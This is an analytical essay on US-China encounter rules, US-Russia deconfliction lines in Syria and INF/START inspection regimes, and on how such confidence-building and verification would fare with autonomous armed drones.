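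None of the four documents is a treaty. The MMCA comes closest, since the State Department's *Maritime Matters* (1998) reproduces it in an official series of treaties and other international agreements. CUES and the air rules are not legally binding. The lawyers Kraska and Pedrozo argue in *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law* (2016) that the air rules do harm by using "should" for safety standards that pilots are already legally obliged to follow. Their complaint about the drafting is reasonable, but it is hard to show that the wording led any pilot to fly more dangerously.

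China had long refused such an agreement because it implied a hostile relationship like the one between Washington and Moscow. According to a news summary from U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, this changed once both governments recognised that they could not reconcile their views of maritime law but also could not let an unintended encounter derail the relationship. The legal dispute so remained unresolved. Lincoln Daily News reported that Chinese officials raised American spy flights during the 2014 talks and that the Americans told them the flights would continue.

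### Collisions and close passes

The worst accident happened three years after the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). On 1 April 2001 a Chinese F-8 fighter and an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane collided about seventy miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot ejected but died. The damaged EP-3 landed on the island, where China held its crew for eleven days until the American ambassador negotiated their release. The two militaries did not hold a special MMCA meeting until September.

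Pedrozo, who served as a legal adviser during MMCA investigations, wrote in 2012 that Chinese pilots had flown their intercepts much more safely since the collision, and that the Chinese navy confronted American ships less often. CUES and the air rules cannot explain these changes, because neither existed yet. The pilot's death and the diplomatic crisis may have made both air forces more careful than a code would have.

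Unsafe approaches resumed despite the air rules. In the spring of 2016, less than a year after the two sides adopted the rules, a Chinese J-10 fighter approached an American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft at high speed over the East China Sea and reportedly closed to within a hundred feet. According to *Flying the Unfriendly Skies* (Cheng, 2016), it was the second unsafe approach in a month.

On 30 September 2018 the destroyer USS Decatur sailed near Gaven Reef, in the disputed Spratly Islands. A Chinese destroyer came within 45 yards of its bow before the American ship turned away to avoid a collision, the US Pacific Fleet told Navy Times (*US Pacific Fleet says Chinese destroyer came dangerously close to Navy ship*, 2018). The crews had no trouble communicating. In a transcript described in Fox News' *Photos reveal a confrontation between US and Chinese warship*, the Chinese ship warned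 by radio that the Decatur would "suffer consequences" if it did not change course, and the Decatur replied that it was conducting innocent passage. China's defence ministry said in a statement carried by BSS that its ship had warned the Decatur to leave after the American ship entered the area without permission.

In October 2023 Ely Ratner, then the US assistant defence secretary for the Indo-Pacific, said that Chinese aircraft had carried out more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft since the autumn of 2021, more than in the previous decade. Intercepts of allied aircraft brought the total to nearly 300. The commander of American forces in the region described a fighter flying 15 feet from an aircraft's wing for 45 minutes. Ratner called the intercepts part of a "centralized and concerted campaign" to change where and how the Americans operated (Garamone, *U.S. Accuses China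 of Conducting 'Centralized, Concerted' Campaign of Harassment of Aircraft*).

These figures come from one side, and the Pentagon released them partly to embarrass the other. The broadcaster Tegna reported that officials stopped short of calling most of the 180 intercepts "unsafe", a term they reserve for the worst cases. Most intercepts overall were uneventful. The Washington Times (2023) reported that an American air force general told a conference that ten in a day was not uncommon. At that rate, there would have been about 7,300 intercepts in two years, and 180 would be about 2.5% of them. Ten was probably a busy day, so the true share is likely higher. But the comparison with the previous decade is harder to dismiss, unless American crews had become much quicker to report a close pass.

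Days after the Pentagon released the count, a Chinese fighter closed on an American B-52 bomber at night. Pacific Air Forces' *Unprofessional Intercept of US B-52 over South China Sea* described the approach as contrary to international air safety rules. KTVZ's *China's unsafe interceptions of US military aircraft have dropped off* reported fewer incidents over the next two months, during which President Biden met Xi Jinping in California. The Pentagon later confirmed that there had been fewer risky intercepts of American aircraft since late 2023 than in the previous two years, though unsafe manoeuvres near allied forces continued.

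The same rules were in force throughout the rise and the fall. A drop within weeks suggests that Chinese commanders could have stopped the risky flying earlier, which supports Ratner's claim of central direction. The drop is harder to explain if the main cause was poor training or a few reckless pilots.

### How the talks stopped and resumed

In August 2022, Beijing suspended the MMCA meetings and other military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The American regional commander said in October 2023 that he had been asking to speak to his Chinese counterparts for two and a half years, since before the suspension, without success.

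The two militaries resumed MMCA meetings in April 2024 and held the annual session that November. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) records that in the same month China refused a meeting with the US defence secretary. This is some evidence that political quarrels had become less likely to disrupt the safety talks, since in 2022 Beijing had cut off the safety talks as well.

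By late 2026 the two sides were meeting fairly often. Officers met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they reviewed how both sides had applied the encounter rules over the past year and set an agenda for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). A separate working group on crisis communication met for the fourth time in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Shanghai meeting overlapped with talks between Presidents Xi and Trump in Shenzhen, so the channel has not faced a serious political test since it reopened.

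On 18 February 2026, more than ten American F-16s flew from South Korea over the Yellow Sea. China sent up fighters as the F-16s approached its air defence identification zone, where it expects foreign aircraft to identify themselves. Financial News' *U.S. and Chinese fighter jets face off near Yellow Sea ADIZs* (2026) reported that neither side entered the other's zone. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Defense Minister Ahn Gyu-baek Protests to USFK Commander*, South Korea's defence minister protested to the American commander, apparently because the Americans had not shared their plans in detail.

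On 20 October the USS Charleston sailed near Sabina Shoal in the Spratlys. China said its navy had "tracked and monitored" the ship, and People's Daily Online's *Chinese navy tracks U.S. warship near Nansha Qundao* (2026) mentions no close pass. No American warship had made such a voyage for more than a year, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中菲互指对方撞船后 美军舰时隔一年多再驶入南中国海岛礁海域* (2026). The calm at sea may therefore be partly due to fewer American challenges to Chinese claims. The same month, the Philippines said a Chinese fighter had repeatedly flown close to one of its patrol aircraft, according to CNA's *China, Philippines trade accusations over South China Sea aircraft encounter* (2026).

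A Beijing think tank, the South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative, estimated that large American reconnaissance aircraft flew about 1,200 missions over the South China Sea in 2025, moderately more than in 2024. It attributed the increase mainly to uncrewed aircraft and new access to Philippine bases. None of the four documents was written for uncrewed aircraft. Neither government appears to have published a comparable count of risky intercepts for 2025 or 2026.

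### Why Beijing has less reason to comply

The main dispute concerns the exclusive economic zone, a belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles wide in which a coastal state controls fishing and other resources. China says that foreign military surveillance there is a hostile act that it may restrict. The United States says that the coastal state's rights cover resources, and that warships and spy planes may operate there as they would on the high seas. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly agreed on navigation rights, and each spied off the other's coast.

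If Beijing wants American surveillance to stop, making it safer is at best a partial success. A close pass warns the American crew and their government that the next flight may end badly. Removing the risk would remove that pressure and make the flights easier to continue. UNCLOS Debate's *China and the U.S. should consider a new agreement to establish guidelines* notes that most meetings between American surveillance craft and Chinese forces are neither unplanned nor even unexpected, so a code for unplanned encounters does not address their cause.

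Chinese writers generally blame the American presence for the danger. Hu Bo, who directs the Beijing think tank, says that American forces have made "closer and more dangerous military approaches" and that their frontline units seem to be on "autopilot". He also thinks Japan and the Philippines now pose a bigger risk than the United States, because they are less willing to accept China's strength and more likely to miscalculate, as quoted in China Military's *US military maintaining high-intensity South China Sea operations raises risks* (2026). Ratner makes a similar complaint about Chinese approaches, but his office released video.

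CUES still does not cover coast guard ships or militia boats (fishing vessels whose crews work for the state), although the collision regulations bind them. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the American surveillance ship USNS Impeccable. Three belonged to the government, including a navy intelligence ship. The other two, both cargo ships, tried to snag the sonar cable the Impeccable was towing, then stopped in front of it and forced an emergency halt. Pedrozo reports that civilian agencies' patrol ships and aircraft carried out most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009. The gap in CUES cannot explain the Decatur incident or the 180 intercepts, in which China's armed forces did the harassing.

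The two governments also disagree about the purpose of military talks. The Department of War says that China uses military contacts as "a tool to punish or reward" American behaviour. Beijing has tended to want political trust before detailed checks, while Washington sees the checks as a way to build trust. Chinese statements on the 2026 meetings fit this description, since they present the talks as carrying out a consensus between the two presidents. A government with this view would see meeting as usual after an insult over Taiwan as rewarding the insult.

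Chinese experts see practical value in contact. Zhou Bo, of the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, welcomed the 2014 memorandum as the first set of confidence-building measures between the two militaries. In *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done* (2015), he added that it somehow put them on an equal footing, although China's forces lagged well behind those of the US. In *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026), the military commentator Song Zhongping argued that the two sides should regularly refine the rules to keep a misjudgment from escalating.

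### Pedrozo's case against a US–China INCSEA

Pedrozo objected to an INCSEA with China in 2012 partly because it would put the two navies on an equal footing. He argued that this would raise the standing of a Chinese navy that was no match for the American one, and might win it a larger share of China's defence budget. His argument is weaker now, because he counted eleven American aircraft carriers and no Chinese ones, and China has since commissioned three.

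He also thought Beijing would use the negotiations to demand minimum distances from its coast, then fewer American flights, and finally none. The Soviets had asked for fixed distances too, and he doubted American negotiators would resist China as firmly. The 2014 talks are evidence against this fear, because the Americans refused to stop the flights and still got a memorandum.

His other objections have held up better. An agreement between navies would not have covered the cargo ships that blocked the Impeccable. China was already bound by collision regulations that, in his view, it broke when it suited Beijing, so he saw no reason to expect better compliance with a new agreement. Events from 2021 to 2023 largely support him on this point, although the existing rules he preferred did not prevent the risky intercepts either.

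Pedrozo acknowledged that China might come to accept the American view of navigation rights as its navy sailed further from home, as the Soviet Union did in 1989. China has shown little sign of this yet in the Spratlys, where it complained in October 2026 that the Charleston had entered without its approval.

### When safety helps only one side

The difficulty with the air rules is how little Beijing gains from complying. Better verification would not have fixed this, because American crews filmed the intercepts and detection was already close to certain. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with T=5, P=1 and δ=0.9, a detection chance of 11% is enough to sustain compliance when mutual compliance is worth R=3. If R falls to 2, because safe encounters also let American surveillance continue undisturbed, the required chance rises to 33%. If R falls to 1, even certain detection does not make compliance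 worthwhile.

Beijing's payoffs can change, however. In late 2023 it seems to have decided that a calmer relationship with Washington was worth more than pressuring American pilots, and risky intercepts became less frequent without any change in the rules. They could increase again just as quickly.

A rule about which way to turn helps both captains if they want to get past each other. Near Gaven Reef, the Chinese captain wanted the Decatur to leave, and giving it more room would not have pressured it to do so. Yet even a government that gains from the risk of a collision usually loses from an actual one, as China did in 2001. The rules can still help prevent a collision, because a pilot who only means to frighten an American crew needs to know which way the American aircraft will turn.

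## Military deconfliction lines over Syria

From the autumn of 2015, American and Russian aircraft bombed targets in Syria while their governments backed opposing sides in its civil war. Their officers spoke by phone almost every day over a deconfliction line, a direct channel through which rival forces tell each other where they will operate and settle close encounters. Israel and Turkey each had a separate arrangement with Russia in the same airspace. Unlike the Russians, Chinese commanders left American requests to talk unanswered for years.

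The best-known military hotline, the Washington–Moscow link of 1963, carried written messages between heads of government. The two sides first used it during the Six-Day War of 1967, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* (2020). Soviet radar could have shown American aircraft heading towards the fighting, but not the reason for their flight. President Johnson told Moscow that they were going to help the USS Liberty, a ship that Israel had attacked.

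The main argument for a hotline is that it is cheap and carries information about intentions that a rival cannot observe. But the caller may lie, the other side may not answer, and leaders who expect to be able to explain themselves may take more risks. A line can also carry threats, as in October 2016, when President Obama used the 1963 Washington–Moscow link to warn Vladimir Putin against interfering in the American election. On the Syria line, colonels and interpreters did most of the talking.

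### What the two sides told each other

Russia gave the Americans vague notice about an hour before its first air strikes on 30 September 2015, according to the newspaper Dawn. The two militaries signed a memorandum on air safety on 20 October. Ferdinando reported in *U.S., Russia Sign Memorandum on Air Safety in Syria* that it required crews to behave professionally and use particular radio frequencies, set up a communication line on the ground, and created a working group to address any problems. It excluded sharing intelligence or targets.

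The memorandum covered both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Russia asked the Americans to keep the exact terms secret. When reporters asked a Pentagon spokesman what a "safe distance" was, he said only that anything that could seem threatening might be a violation, according to Inside Defense's *US, Russia sign Syrian airspace agreement*. He described the ground line as a backup, because crews who followed the rules would not normally need to talk.

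The deconfliction line operated day and night between the American air operations centre at Al Udeid in Qatar and Russia's Khmeimim air base in Syria. An American general told The Washington Times (2017) that his staff spoke to the Russians 15 to 20 times a day. Some calls were scheduled, while in others a Russian officer announced a planned strike and asked whether the Americans had friendly forces in the area.

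*Collision Avoidance* (Weiss and Ng, 2019) describes how the Americans disclosed only enough information to keep Russian forces out of the way. US law barred military cooperation with Russia, and commanders wanted to protect their own plans. The Americans did tell Russia where some of their special forces were, so that Russian aircraft would not bomb them. Such disclosure protects troops only if the other side wants to avoid hitting them.

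Ground forces needed a separate channel by 2017, when the two coalitions were closing in on the same Islamic State territory. That year a Russian general phoned his American counterpart, Stephen Townsend, and gave American troops 48 hours to leave their base at al-Tanf. Townsend asked whether they were going to talk or fight, and the Russian backed down. A young airman on night duty in Qatar had to interpret the exchange. Robert Hamilton, the US Army colonel who first ran the new ground channel, recounts this in the Stanley Center's *The Weirdest War* (2022). His team had four interpreters, who could mute the phone and discuss what a Russian officer meant before anyone replied.

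The two sides also divided territory along the Euphrates. Russian forces and their allies would stay mostly west of the river, and the Americans and their partners, the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), mostly east. Officers worked out detailed terms in Amman in the autumn of 2017. Neither capital approved them during the campaign, but Hamilton reports that both sides generally respected them. The boundary was close to self-enforcing on the ground, where each side wanted to defeat Islamic State without fighting the other. It worked less well in the air. The American-led coalition said that Russian and Syrian aircraft flew east of the river six to eight times a day in late 2017, and a Russian jet nearly collided with an American fighter.

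### The 27-minute delay

On 17 September 2016, coalition aircraft bombed Syrian government troops near Deir ez-Zor after analysts mistook them for Islamic State fighters. A Russian officer called the hotline to report the mistake. He waited 27 minutes for an American he knew to come to the phone before passing on the message, according to U.S. Air Forces Central Command's *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016). The coalition stopped bombing as soon as it understood the message. Dawn's *Big blunders behind botched US-led strike in Syria in September* reported that 15 of the strikes, nearly half of the total, took place during the delay.

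Personal trust between officers helped INCSEA, but here the wish to speak to a familiar person led to deaths. A rule requiring whoever answers to take an urgent message would have been better, and the investigators recommended something similar.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mistaken Targeting, Communication Delays Caused Strike on Syrian Forces* reported that the Americans took the unusual step of telling the Russians before the attack where they planned to strike, but the officer who called gave the wrong location. If he had given the right one, the Russians might have objected before the first bomb fell. The chief investigator still credited this call with giving the Russians the chance to call back. The line therefore shortened the attack, and this is some of the clearest evidence that it worked, because it comes from an inquiry that embarrassed the Americans.

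### Turkey and the Su-24

Russia said in October 2015 that it had set up direct contact with Turkey's military to prevent incidents near the Syrian border, according to UNIAN's *Russia sets up contact with Turkish military after it downs aircraft*. Russia announced this after Turkey shot down a drone of unknown origin. On 24 November, a Turkish F-16 shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber. One of the bomber's two crew members died, as did a marine on the rescue mission.

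According to the Turkish Embassy in Washington's *Press Release on Violation of the Turkish Airspace*, Turkish radar operators warned two unidentified aircraft ten times in five minutes, and both then entered Turkish airspace for 17 seconds. Russia insisted that the bomber never left Syria, but the United States said it had independently confirmed that the bomber did.

Turkey's radio warnings may never have reached the Su-24's crew. Turkey used an international emergency frequency that the aircraft's radio could not receive, according to The Aviationist's *Turkish Air Force F-16s ambushed the Su-24 Fencer* (2015). Turkey said it had also used an agreed channel, but Russia said it had recorded no call on it. Neither government's statement mentions anyone using the direct military contact during the five minutes of warnings.

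Russia said it had given the Americans the bombers' operating area and altitudes beforehand. Al Arabiya's *Russia didn't give downed jet's flight plan to U.S* (2015) reports that two US officials denied receiving such detailed plans. A Russian spokesman later alleged that the Americans had passed the information to Turkey, which used it to ambush the bomber. There is no public proof of this, but sharing plans can create such suspicion. A Turkish official, however, said that Turkey would not have fired if it had known the aircraft was Russian. If he was telling the truth, giving Turkey the flight plan could have prevented the shooting.

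Two days later, Russia suspended its hotline with Turkey, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Russian defence ministry says suspends cooperation with Turkish military* (2015). This removed the channel when another mistake would have been most dangerous. By contrast, the most senior American officer, General Joseph Dunford, contacted his Russian counterpart and told him that the United States would defend itself. Weiss and Ng think this helped prevent rash Russian moves, and the two officers' contact became a lasting channel for serious problems. Russia and Turkey signed their own flight-safety memorandum, covering drones as well as aeroplanes, in January 2017.

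### Israel and the Il-20

Deconfliction between Israel and Russia was harder because Israeli aircraft were attacking forces allied with Russia. Warning Russia well before a strike would protect Russian crews, but the warning might also reach the people Israel meant to bomb. The hotline still worked well for simple accidents. Less than a week after the Su-24 incident, Putin and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, praised the hotline after a Russian plane strayed into Israeli airspace, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Security Update*.

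On 17 September 2018, Israeli jets struck a Syrian military facility near Latakia. Syrian air defences fired back and hit a Russian Il-20 surveillance plane, killing all 15 people aboard. According to a Russian defence ministry timeline reproduced in the blog post *Russian MoD*, Israel gave notice at 21:39 and began its attack at 21:40. Israel said it had alerted Russia as the two sides had agreed, and blamed indiscriminate Syrian fire.

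The short warning is probably only part of the explanation. By the ministry's account, the missile hit the Il-20 at 22:03, 23 minutes after the strike began, which left time to move the plane or tell the Syrians where it was. St. Louis Jewish Light's *Russia claims Israel provided it with 'misleading' information* reports Russia's further complaint that Israel had given a misleading location, which kept the crew from reaching a safe area. But Russia's ally Syria fired the missile, and the ministry acknowledged that Russian and Syrian forces used different systems for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, a problem that a call from Israel to Russia could not fix.

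Russia said it had sent Israel 310 notifications under their arrangement and received only 25, usually just before an attack. A Russian spokesman said that on the American line, by contrast, both sides gave prior notice. The comparison helped Russia's case against Israel, but it was also unusual praise for an arrangement with the United States. Russia called Israel's conduct hostile and threatened a response, but an Israeli official said within days that coordination was unchanged, according to The Jordan Times' *Israel says keeps Syria freedom of action despite downed Russia plane* (2018).

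### The fight near Khasham

In early February 2018, American officers watched a pro-government force gather near a post where about 30 US special forces soldiers were working with the SDF. The post was close to the village of Khasham, eight kilometres east of the Euphrates boundary. The Americans reminded the Russians over the deconfliction line that US troops were there, according to U.S. Central Command's *Department Of Defense Press Briefing by Lieutenant General Harrigian* (2018). Russian officers said they did not control the fighters, although American equipment had picked up Russian speech on the force's radios.

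The force attacked with tanks and artillery on the evening of 7 February. American officials spent the first 15 minutes phoning the Russians and urging them to stop the attack, according to a New York Times reconstruction that SBS republished as *How a four-hour battle between Russian mercenaries and US commandos unfolded*. After the calls and warning shots failed, American aircraft bombed the attackers for about three hours. According to US documents, 200 to 300 of the attackers died, though Russia and Syria gave lower figures. No Americans were hurt.

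American officials believed that most of the attackers were Russian mercenaries, probably from the Wagner Group, a private company with close ties to the Kremlin. But in *American Fury*, two militia members told Der Spiegel that the Russians stationed nearby did not take part, though some died. It is also unclear whether the Russian officers on the phone were lying. In *Russian and American De-confliction Efforts in Syria* (2018), Hamilton judged it unlikely that the attack went ahead without Russian approval or at least prior knowledge. Weiss and Ng allow that a rivalry between Wagner's owner and the defence ministry might have kept local commanders uninformed.

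True or not, the denial probably helped contain the fight. The Americans could destroy the attacking force without treating the clash as a battle with the Russian army, and Moscow had less reason to avenge men it had disowned. But a government that can disown a force can also use it to test an opponent at little risk to itself, and the deconfliction line gave the Americans no way to establish who had ordered the attack.

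Calls may have worked better a few weeks later. According to Roblin's *Did Russia and America Almost Go to War in Syria?*, the Americans saw another Syrian force assembling in March and phoned the Russians, and the attack apparently did not happen. The heavy losses in February must have made the second warning easier to believe.

### When the danger was deliberate

In June 2016 Russian aircraft bombed the al-Tanf base. American officers called the hotline immediately, but the aircraft struck again 90 minutes later. In September 2017 Russian officers repeatedly announced strikes on supposed Islamic State positions in front of the advancing SDF. The Americans replied that their own troops and partners were there, and most of the strikes went ahead. In these cases the Russians already had the information a deconfliction line is meant to provide.

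Hamilton thinks Russian commanders created some of these dangers to force a conversation. The September strikes led to a face-to-face meeting, which let Russian and Syrian forces keep a small area they had just seized east of the river. The attack at Khasham started from that area. A channel for settling dangerous incidents can therefore reward a side for causing them.

Russian pilots also harassed American drones in July 2023. American commanders reported that on 5 July Russian fighters dropped parachute flares in front of three MQ-9 drones, and that one pilot lit his afterburner directly ahead of a drone. On 23 July a flare badly damaged another MQ-9's propeller, but its operators flew it back to base. Russian officers complained that the Americans were flying drones without clearing the flights with them. The 2015 memorandum covered drones, but calls on the deconfliction line could do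 little to stop pilots from harassing them deliberately.

Regular American and Russian forces avoided a battle with each other during the years of heaviest fighting. Hamilton partly credits the deconfliction line for this, as do Weiss and Ng. Hamilton ran part of the line, so he is not a neutral judge, and nobody can count the collisions that calls prevented. Both governments also badly wanted to avoid a war. Encounters in the air fell sharply in early 2018 partly because Russian aircraft had moved to another part of Syria.

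### If the aircraft were autonomous

A phone call is far too slow to interrupt an exchange between machines. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 500 miles an hour, get almost 27 kilometres closer every minute. If two automated systems each took two seconds to answer the other's move, they could make 450 moves in the 15 minutes that American officers spent on the phone at Khasham. In exchanges that fast, the machines would need to signal each other directly, as airliners' collision-avoidance systems do.

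Of the Syrian cases, the Su-24 incident most closely resembles an encounter between autonomous systems. President Erdogan called the shooting an "automatic reaction" to standing instructions, so the important decision had been made before the bomber appeared. Software would also follow instructions set in advance, and the best time to influence it is when its owner writes them or loads the latest flight plans. Setting rules in advance is a part of deconfliction that could survive automation well, since a drone can store a boundary such as the Euphrates and stay on its side even if it loses contact with its operators.

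Sharing plans is harder if the drone chooses its own route. Its owner may be able to promise only that it will stay within a certain area, below a certain height, until a certain time. A larger area gives the drone more freedom but gives the rival less information about where it will be. The information also has to be correct and reach whatever system might fire, which is difficult even for people. In 2016 the US gave Russia the wrong location for a planned strike, and in 2018 a Syrian missile crew shot down an allied Russian plane.

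After the first shots, a call could still prevent more if both owners can reach their machines. The coalition stopped bombing in 2016 because its controllers could talk to the pilots. If a drone is out of contact, the rival has to decide whether to believe the drone owner's denial while the drone is still flying. The US–China channel for AI incidents faces the same problem.

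## Inspection under the INF and START treaties, and the problem of software

An officer who answers a deconfliction line has little evidence beyond the caller's word. Three nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow let each side check for itself through inspections: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 and New START of 2010. All three have now ended. Their inspectors looked for missiles, which are easier to find than forbidden software because they are large, slow to build and hard to hide at short notice.

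### How the checks worked

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side first gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites. Over 90 days, inspectors visited every declared site, 31 on the American side and 133 on the Soviet side, to confirm the lists. They then watched crews destroy the missiles, confirmed site closures, and made a limited number of short-notice visits each year. By May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to the U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

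Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at the gate of one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Votkinsk had produced the banned SS-20 and was still producing the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile. *A Status Report on INF Inspections* notes that the two missiles look very similar from the outside, so it helped to have inspectors there to check what left the plant.

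Official counts of INF inspections conflict. The State Department's fact sheet lists 851 inspections by the United States and 540 by the Soviet side. Five days after its release, an American ambassador said in Moscow that the United States had carried out 540 and the other parties 311, a total of 851 (Steiner (2001), in *INF Commemoration*). The ambassador's version is probably right. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) lists 459 American inspections by June 1994, excluding those at the factory gate. The quota allowed 80 more before inspections ended in 2001, which would bring the total to 539.

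START I and New START limited long-range weapons instead of banning them, so inspectors had to count them. START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, based partly on telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. The resulting total could be far from the real number. In July 2009 the treaty's data showed more than 5,900 deployed American warheads, while the Pentagon put the number below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010).

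Under New START, each side declared how many warheads each missile carried. Inspectors arrived at short notice, chose a missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. Each missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier, which inspectors could check against the list. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes a further rule for the plant at Votkinsk, where permanent monitoring had ended. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the plant, which gave the United States time to watch for it by satellite.

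Such notices passed through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two government offices that exchange messages between Washington and Moscow. *New START Treaty Implementation Update* counted more than 2,300 of them in a little over a year. By February 2023 the total was 25,449, or about six a day. The two sides had also exchanged full sets of data 42 times and carried out 328 inspections. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, so both used nearly all of their quota until the COVID-19 pandemic halted visits in March 2020.

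Satellites did much of the monitoring between inspections, and the treaties protected them. In the U.S. State Department's *INF Treaty* (1987), each party promises not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of verification (mainly satellites and other remote sensors) and not to conceal things from them. New START contained the same promises.

### How the treaties ended

INF inspections stopped on 31 May 2001, as the treaty had provided, but the ban on the missiles continued. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under START I, according to the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections*. Washington and Moscow later accused each other of violating the INF Treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2019, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *INF Treaty*. By then there had been no INF inspections for 18 years, so each side had to rely on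 its own intelligence.

START I expired on 5 December 2009, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*. New START replaced it in February 2011, and the two presidents extended it for five years in 2021.

Inspections under New START never resumed after the pandemic. Russia refused to host them from 2022, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that Moscow's conditions for returning included an end to American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States did the same in response. The United States still notified Russia of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, according to the U.S. State Department (2023).

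The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) could not certify that Russia was complying. Relying on satellites and other remote sources, American officials thought Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits but "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during 2024. Their estimate would have been more precise if an inspector could have chosen a missile and counted its warheads.

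In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea, but Washington did not formally reply, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) quoted Trump's call that day for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", but added that no negotiations were under way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* gave a more hopeful account, citing reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking. China declined to join any talks on reductions.

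The inspections ended because of a pandemic and a war, not because the methods had failed. But every visit needed the host's consent. The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that the three powers will admit each other's inspectors soon, and one of its researchers has helped design a scheme that would use remote sensing instead. Satellites can count missile silos and bombers, but they can't inspect software.

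### What a random inspection can find

Inspectors do not have to examine everything. Suppose a state declares 100 armed uncrewed vehicles, 5 of which break the rules, and inspectors choose 18 at random, the number of visits that New START allowed each side in a year. The inspectors miss the cheating only if all five violators are among the 82 vehicles they leave out. The first violator escapes with a chance of 82 in 100, the second with a chance of 81 in 99, and so on:

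(82 × 81 × 80 × 79 × 78) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.36

The chance of finding at least one is therefore about 64%. If the same five vehicles are still in violation a year later, a second random sample raises the chance to 87%. In the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma, 64% is well above the 11% needed in calm times but slightly below the 67% needed in a crisis.

This calculation covers only declared vehicles, and it assumes that an inspector who examines a violator will recognise it. That was reasonable for an SS-20, but if the violation is a software mode that lets a drone fire without human confirmation, the owner can delete it before the visit and reload it afterwards. If the owner deletes the mode from nine out of ten violating vehicles before an inspector reaches them, the 64% chance of detection falls to about 9%. If it deletes the mode from all of them, the chance is zero however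 many vehicles the inspectors examine.

The violation could also extend beyond five vehicles. A state that wanted 100 extra missiles had to build and hide each one, but it can send the same software update to a whole fleet of drones. The fleet could comply on the day of the inspection and break the rule the next morning.

Altmann concludes in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that it is "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack autonomously, even if its owner lets inspectors read the code. A complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and gun mounts. Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban, since around 40 countries already own armed drones.

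### When proof of compliance helps an attacker

States could allow much more intrusive inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states usually refuse because inspection also reveals military secrets. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. A deal works only if monitoring is good enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, but doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

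The first requirement takes this form:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

A secret attempt to arm costs k and succeeds within one period with probability λ. G is how much better off the cheating state is with the new weapon than under the punishment for getting caught, and δ is the weight of the next period, as before. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance. The cheating state loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known. If the attempt fails, the monitors notice it with probability τ, and the cheating state loses the reward in that case too.

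A weapon that is quick to acquire, or that would greatly shift the balance of power, needs a higher τ. The second requirement puts a ceiling on τ. If deterring cheating takes a 60% chance of detection, but anything above 40% would show the other side where to strike, no level of inspection will work. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this ceiling, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however tempting the cheating.

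Software also makes the first requirement harder to meet. The model assumes that a state can arm only a little in one period and that everyone learns of a successful attempt immediately, but a state can install a forbidden mode in minutes without telling anyone.

The historical cases mostly fit the argument. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They did not agree to limit air forces, because factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft and only inspectors could have detected the switch. The British Admiralty opposed inspection partly because it would have exposed how depleted the country's stocks of war material were.

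Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also handled Saddam's personal security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide.

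The INF negotiations show how better inspection procedures can help. The United States first proposed inspections at any place and time, then realised it could not accept such visits to its own factories. In the second round it proposed access to only one production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing technical details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman credit this with making the treaty possible. But Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals' objections mostly protected waste and incompetence, and different leaders might have refused the same sensor.

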